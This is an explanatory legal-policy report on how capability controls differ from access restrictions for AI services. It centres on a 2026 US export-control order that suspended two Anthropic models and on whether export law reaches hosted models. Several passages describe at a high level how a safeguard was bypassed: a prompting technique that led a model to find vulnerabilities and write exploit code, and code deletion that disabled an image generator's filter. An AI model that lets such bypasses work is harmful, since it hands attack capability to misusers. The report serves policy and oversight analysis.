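# Legal grounds for restricting dangerous AI capabilities and for restricting access to AI services

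## How does restricting a dangerous capability differ from restricting access to a service?

The same general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, explain how an enzyme works and find the mistake in a set of accounts. The most advanced models, which the industry calls frontier models, can also find weaknesses in other people's software and write code that exploits them. A government that fears such an ability can impose two kinds of legal rule. A *capability control* targets a defined dangerous ability, such as writing working cyberattack code. An *access restriction* changes who may use an AI service, or whether the service runs at all. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, alarmed about hacking, ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everybody.

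*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes a similar distinction between "usage restrictions", which make it hard to use a system for a particular purpose, and "user restrictions", which keep particular people from using it. The paper classes both as restrictions on capabilities. That is reasonable from an attacker's side, since someone who cannot log in and someone whose request is refused both lose the dangerous ability. The difference is large for everyone else, because losing access to a service also means losing its harmless uses. A student could lose help with grammar because of what a stranger might do with malware. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restrictions on capabilities are justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the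 intervention can be targeted.

A capability control also needs a test for what counts as dangerous, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Under a capability-based test, any model with a sensitive ability counts as dangerous. Nearly every frontier model has such an ability, so this test could cover nearly all of them. Hoefer still takes it seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and because the test is far easier to administer when officials don't have to know what every rival model can already do.

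### Where law can act on an AI system

The earliest stage at which a dangerous capability can be restricted is training, when a developer uses specialised chips to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats training as much easier to restrict than running a model, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A limit on training takes nothing away from existing users, but it is a poor way to remove one ability because models do not learn abilities separately. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview, the April 2026 forerunner of the two models in the June dispute, became skilled at hacking through training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, although Anthropic did not train it on any security tasks.

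Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, cites evidence that this can be ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though it risks weakening useful abilities too. Making a finished model reliably "unlearn" something dangerous is still a research goal in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

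Anyone who has a finished model's weights can run a copy of it. The provider of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. A host can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update, and nobody can recall the copies. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy. The report also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

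A rule about model weights matters a great deal before the weights are published, but it hardly affects ordinary users of a hosted model because they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an export control on the weights of Anthropic's models would mostly affect the company's own foreign staff, including some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem.

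Law can also apply to *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. Developers train some of these into the model. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. The two models in the June dispute differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted cyber-defenders, has fewer. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Users of a model with open weights may not need a jailbreak. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code turned off the safety filter in early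 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

A government can restrict access to a service by ordering the provider to suspend it or by requiring the provider to check each customer's identity. Such checks are harder when people use a finished model than when they train one. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers who rent computing power for long training runs with the many small requests, often generated by software, that a finished model receives. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Duties on cloud hosts don't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

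### Four measures compared

| Measure | What it targets | Who loses what | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on helping users build a weapon | Assistance to a weapons project | People seeking that help lose it; others keep the service | Yes, though help already given stays given |
| Required safeguard | A category of requests or answers | All users lose that category, and some harmless requests with it | Yes; the provider can loosen or remove the filter |
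| Bar on foreign users | A group of people, whatever they ask | Foreign users and staff lose everything the model does | Yes, by licence or by lifting the order |
| Withdrawal of a whole model | The service itself | Every user loses everything the model does | Yes for a hosted model, though not the lost time; open-weight copies never went away |

US export rules already contain something close to the weapons ban. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that a US person or company needs a licence before "supporting" the development of missiles or of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Support includes any service that the provider knows may assist such work. This knowledge requirement makes the rule narrow, because a company answering millions of automated requests will seldom know what any one customer is building. In practice,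 the company would probably comply by adding filters, so the ban would work much like a required safeguard.

A safeguard burdens legitimate users more when it catches more harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers passed risky requests to a weaker model, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported the company's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran without this happening. The burden falls more heavily on people who defend computer networks, because their work involves frequent questions about vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier it added to end the June dispute blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

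A bar on foreign users matches the danger least closely, because it blocks a foreigner who only wants translations but not a criminal with a US passport. Its advantage is that officials can relax it for individual people or firms. On 26 June, the US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

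Withdrawal is the broadest of the four. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Customers lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, for nearly three weeks until it returned on 1 July, but they could still use the company's other models.

### Why the two kinds merge for a hosted model

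A hosted model's dangerous and harmless abilities sit in the same weights, and providers rely largely on filters to keep users from the dangerous ones. These filters block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and still suspects that no provider can achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks today.

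If officials learn of a new jailbreak and do not trust the filter, the narrow remedy is a better filter. But building and testing one takes time, and in June the controls ended only after eighteen days. Switching the model off takes hours and leaves no gap in protection. It is the surest way to remove a dangerous capability immediately, but it also removes all the model's other capabilities.

A restriction on users can widen in the same way. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew access for all users.

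The legal dispute over who may use a service therefore becomes a dispute over how good its safeguards are. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of a model is an "export", and he reasons that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that the existing filters were not good enough. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

How much the two kinds of restriction overlap depends a good deal on preparation. Anthropic had already split one model into a guarded and a less guarded version for different users, and Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for named organisations before the public regained access to Fable 5. If a working identity check had been in place on 12 June, the order need not have affected American users.

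An order to withdraw an open-weight model leaves existing copies running, and according to *The Closing Window*, verifying that every copy of a trained model is gone is prohibitively difficult. The power to switch a model off therefore works best on hosted models, which are also the easiest for a provider to repair.

### What "infrastructure" means here

To call an AI service infrastructure is to claim that many people rely on it, that they have few substitutes, and that an interruption would seriously harm them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the June order that an administrative order can remove a hosted frontier model at any time and without notice.

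Customers may not be able to replace a restricted AI service easily. Those who lost Fable 5 could turn to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's, but a firm that has built its product around one model must test and adjust that product before switching, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the cost. In October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still listed the difficulty and cost of switching for government agencies among the questions Congress might ask.

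Calling an AI service "infrastructure" does not by itself create a legal duty to keep supplying it. A power company has to keep supplying a hospital because the law imposes a duty to serve. The hospital may come to need an AI model just as badly, but that dependence alone does not oblige the provider to keep serving it. Regulators already use the word "infrastructure" without imposing that duty. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for rented computing power, that would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain transactions.

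### Statutes, the APA and the Constitution

A US agency has only the powers Congress has given it by statute. A president can direct how agencies use those powers but cannot add to them by executive order. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that Congress has enacted no general regime for stopping AI systems. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give no one the power to interrupt a system. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are best read as rough.

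Officials who want to act must therefore rely on a statute written for another purpose. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the options, including defence production, export control, emergency powers and consumer protection laws, and concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. The choice of statute also shapes the restriction. Export law covers items and foreign persons, so officials who use it to address a worry about hacking end up with a rule about nationality.

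The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how agencies use their powers. To make a binding rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. A person harmed by an agency's action can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary, beyond the agency's statutory authority or unconstitutional.

The Constitution limits both Congress and agencies. The most relevant parts for AI are the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process, and the First, which protects speech, especially against prior restraints (rules that forbid speech in advance or require permission for it). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and classes limits on open release or API access as prior restraints.

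A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over military uses of the company's models shows how much the choice of statute can matter. After the dispute, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge in California threw out the designation made under section 3252 of title 10 in August 2026, finding that it violated the APA and the First and Fifth Amendments. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under section 4713 of title 41.

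The export control statute, as published on GovInfo, exempts actions taken under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first proposing it or taking public comments, and the company cannot bring an ordinary APA challenge. It can still challenge the requirement on constitutional grounds, and it may be able to argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its authority under the statute.

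## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Concern about one capability, hacking, led the US government to issue an order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

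### The launch and the earlier suspicions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Some press accounts give an April date for "Mythos", which refers to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected companies under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers find them. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos Preview users could upgrade to Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Fable 5 opened to the public.

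Before the launch, Anthropic had offered outside testers rewards for jailbreaks, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), by the news site Axios, cites an unnamed source close to Anthropic who said the government knew the release date in advance and did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another unnamed source on Anthropic's side told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

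Officials were considering export controls before anyone reported the jailbreak, partly over access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas, and how Anthropic later added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House had threatened export controls over that episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

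### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed a safeguard. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

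Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

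Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source says a government caller told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. Amodei took part in three calls that day. He argued that the bypass was narrow. Officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he did not. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

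About four hours before the letter, Anthropic received a demand by telephone to remove the models for everybody within 90 minutes. The letter took effect immediately and restricted only transfers abroad and access by foreign persons. Some accounts, including Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, mistakenly treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

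That order of events supports the argument in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do it. The article also says officials knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off. The phone call shows what officials wanted, but not how much they knew about Anthropic's ability to check nationality.

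### What the letter ordered

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item. The main instruction in the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes this instruction.

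Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions covered:

- sending a model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which export law calls a *deemed export* because it treats the release as an export to that person's own country.

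A "foreign person" is an organisation incorporated abroad, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, but not a colleague with a green card. It made no exception for allies. Britain asked for one and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

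Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a provision of the export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either ground covers people who merely use a hosted model.

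Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity or the jailbreak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply and told Anthropic how to apply for a licence. The requirement had no end date and would last until Commerce sent another letter.

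The published terms did not require Anthropic to cut off US citizens inside the United States, but Anthropic had no working way to check nationality, and any mistake could have led to criminal penalties.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks considered any bypass that made a cyberweapon usable plainly serious. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic fixed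 the problem.

Anthropic had given its account the day before in its statement on the shutdown. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that in the demonstration it reviewed, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

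In a more detailed account on 30 June, Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is better evidence on severity than the administration made public, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

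Anthropic's account changed in one respect. On 12 June it said the model had found flaws, but it disclosed only in its later statement that the model had also written exploit code in one case.

Anthropic and the administration were also partly judging different things. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its results, which anyone could have obtained elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other models did not raise the same concern because they had not reached Mythos's level. By that standard, even a bypass with trivial results can be alarming, because it suggests that the filter guarding a much more powerful ability might fail again. Anthropic answers that the bypass let through only requests in the filters' safety margin, not the dangerous ones behind it. It also reports that Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards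 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Amodei clearly resisted withdrawing the model voluntarily, but the company did produce an improved filter before the controls ended.

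The government may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the letter's military-intelligence ground better than the jailbreak does. But it remains a suspicion, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

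### What users lost

Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been public for little more than three days. Most of the documented losses are interrupted work and cancelled trials.

Software that called Fable 5 stopped getting answers. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026). The developer Reza Rezvani wrote about losing the model in the middle of a project in *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Gorvernment* (2026). Developers in Canada who worked for Legion, a legal technology start-up, also lost access, SC Magazine UK reports, and Legion sued the government on 23 June.

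Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, wrote in a post quoted by CXM (2026) that researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been "piloting it". His wording suggests that hospitals were running trials rather than using the model in routine care. The post is some evidence of disruption, but not of harm to patients.

Anthropic had promised subscribers that its paid plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but they got it for only the first four days. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost a tool they used at work.

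The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people Anthropic had chosen to defend important software. In an open letter of 14 June, cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, partly because the controls kept American security professionals from using the models for defence. More than 120 eventually signed it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

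### What members of Congress asked

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The members asked why Commerce saw a military-intelligence risk, which technical evaluations it had relied on and who had carried them out. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones still in public use, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard.

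The members also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, how long they then waited before issuing the order, and whether they had shown the company the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem. They asked who would decide whether to restore public access, and by what criteria, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler addressed part of this at the July hearing, saying that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of Commerce handled such assessments.

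### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By 18 June, Politico reported work on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

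Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes them as more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign staff therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

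The first letter did not require a licence for American employees of American companies in the United States. But these companies regained access to Mythos 5 only when the Commerce Department put them on its list, so a rule about foreign access ended up limiting which Americans could use the model.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer. SC Magazine UK attributes the return to a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic describes an improved filter and mentions no such system.

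Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. After that, they had to pay for it with credits. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

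## Does US export control law reach the use of a hosted model?

Commerce withdrew the June controls after eighteen days without settling whether it had the power to impose them. Before then, export law had dealt with things that leave the country or are given to a foreigner, such as a chip, a program or a set of plans. A person who uses a hosted model receives only answers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these laws to just using a model. Under the published rules, the government has a good case for controlling a model's weights, a respectable one for controlling certain answers, and a weak one for barring every foreigner from the service.

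### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR, which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning civilian items that also have military or similar uses. The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Treasury runs sanctions.

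BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number, a technical description and its own licence requirements. Advanced AI chips, for example, are listed under 3A090. Unlisted items of US origin can still need a licence under "catch-all" controls, which depend on who will use the item and for what (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

An is-informed letter can apply a catch-all control to a single company immediately, and BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter, S&P Global reported. Fewer departments may therefore be involved in requiring a licence than in deciding whether to grant one.

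The June letter covered both transfers abroad and deemed exports, which are releases to foreign persons inside the United States. Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent something abroad if the user is in Toronto, or that it released something if the user is a Canadian in Boston.

### Is a model an item the rules cover?

Export control rules fit a model's weights best, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain closed models on the control list under a new number, 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The June letter did not rely on 4E091 or create a new classification for models.

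Instead, the letter named the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. "The model" could mean the file of weights, the program running on Anthropic's servers, or the whole service, including its filters and customer accounts. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the letter did not specify which of these it controlled.

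ECRA defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce never identified which item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary for. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it is weak evidence that the drafters had anything like Fable 5 in mind.

The Commerce Department can probably control the weights. A catch-all control can apply to any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the control list, so the department only has to show that the weights are US technology or software. It could then require a licence before Anthropic gave a foreign engineer access to them, but that would not affect customers.

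### Does the exclusion for published material apply?

The EAR do not apply to technology or software that is published, meaning publicly available without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic, which had opened Fable 5 to the public three days before the letter, could rely on this exclusion.

The obvious difficulty with this argument is that Anthropic had opened a service to the public but kept the weights to itself, so nobody outside the company could copy the model or pass it on. Mythos 5 was not open to the public even as a service. The exclusion suits open-weight models much better, but classification number 4E091 covered only closed ones.

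But the exclusion also creates a problem for Commerce. If a customer receives the model by sending a prompt, then Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which looks much like publishing it. If the customer does not receive the model, Anthropic has not exported it by answering. Commerce might reply that customers accept terms of use, and that material supplied with restrictions on passing it on does not count as published.

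### Does answering a prompt release technology?

BIS has addressed remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions from companies. DeButts (2014) sets them side by side.

In January 2009, BIS considered cloud computing, in which customers run their own calculations on a provider's machines. It concluded that the EAR do not cover the service itself, so long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. If a customer uses the service to send controlled data abroad, the provider is not the exporter. The provider does not have to police its servers, but a separate restriction applies if it knows that its service will directly assist certain weapons-related activities. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that it will.

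The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with foreign staff. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS required no deemed-export licence for foreign IT administrators who maintain a provider's cloud systems. BIS reasoned that a provider that ships no controlled technology is not an exporter. The opinion seems to support the view that Anthropic needs no licence for foreign employees who only use or maintain the service, but it gives little support for extending that view to engineers who can access the weights.

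The third opinion, from November 2014, is the closest to the June dispute. A company had asked BIS (2014) about online stores where customers use a program's full features in the cloud without downloading it. BIS kept to its earlier position because, as another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2014), explains, the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Someone using Fable 5 is in much the same position, since the program stays on the provider's server and only the result reaches the user.

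All three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. They are guidance, so Commerce can change its position, but the cloud industry had relied on them for years and the June letter contained no notice of a change.

A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. The Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A person using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

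The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. If the foreigner in Boston may have a copy of the program, it would be odd to bar him from sending it questions. The exclusion does not help the user in Toronto, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. That user has to rely on the argument that the program never leaves the server.

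#### The distillation argument

Commerce could argue that people can extract a model through its answers. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the replies. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities in this way. On this view, access to the service gives a determined foreign laboratory much of what it would gain from the weights.

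The Harvard Law Review answers that distillation is only a possibility, like reverse engineering of object code, and that BIS has not treated such a possibility as a release. This reading of the rules is persuasive, although distillation from a hosted model is a more practical threat than the comparison suggests. Because distillation requires a very large number of queries, the threat would support limits on bulk use, or a bar on particular laboratories, far better than it would support cutting off someone who uses the model to translate a letter.

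#### The argument from outputs

Commerce could also argue that the model's answers are themselves exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the best case for this. Both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

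The Law Reform Institute, with help from an ITAR expert, asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon. The institute presented this as a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check the answers. The test also used the State Department's weapons list, so it is not evidence that Commerce's rules, the EAR, cover help with hacking. Rozenshtein thinks they arguably do, because they cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use such items counts as technology.

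This argument avoids much of the difficulty with the 2009 opinion, because BIS was considering customers who produced their own data on rented machines, whereas an AI model composes the answer and the user abroad only receives it. Just Security concludes that the company that built and runs the model is the most defensible candidate for the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user jailbroke its model. The exclusion for published material would not cover every answer, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a reply to one person is not a publication.

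Even so, the argument supports a fairly narrow rule. Help with French grammar, for example, is not controlled technology, even when a foreigner asks for it. The Harvard Law Review observes that the June letter targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone make. To justify barring foreigners from all answers, Commerce would have to rely on Rozenshtein's precautionary argument that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the controlled ones.

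A rule about model outputs would be hard to follow. Just Security gives the example of information that a company can send to a Canadian in Canada without a licence. Giving the same information to a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Classifying a technical document can take an expert hours, but a hosted model must respond within seconds, without reliable information about who is asking.

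### Does section 744.22 support a worldwide bar?

Lutnick had to base the licence requirement on a catch-all control, and he chose one on foreign military intelligence. That regulation, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a group of embargoed countries that includes Iran and North Korea. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is intended for military intelligence in one of these countries. BIS can also require a licence where the exporter has no such knowledge, by informing it that "specific exports" carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, those countries' military-intelligence bodies.

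The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation, and the June letter named no such use.

The government's best argument relies on the word "diversion". The regulation covers military intelligence organisations wherever they are located, and an item sent to a harmless buyer in Germany can end up in Moscow. Similarly, an intelligence officer can reach a hosted model by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country, so a licence requirement limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about military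 intelligence.

The phrase "specific exports" is much harder to read as every export to every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence regardless of country or use. In ECRA's statement of policy, which CustomsMobile reproduces, Congress also called for national security controls that focus on core technologies and other items capable of posing a serious threat. Commerce can argue that its letter was focused because it covered two models, but the letter applied equally to a Chinese intelligence bureau and a Canadian legal technology firm.

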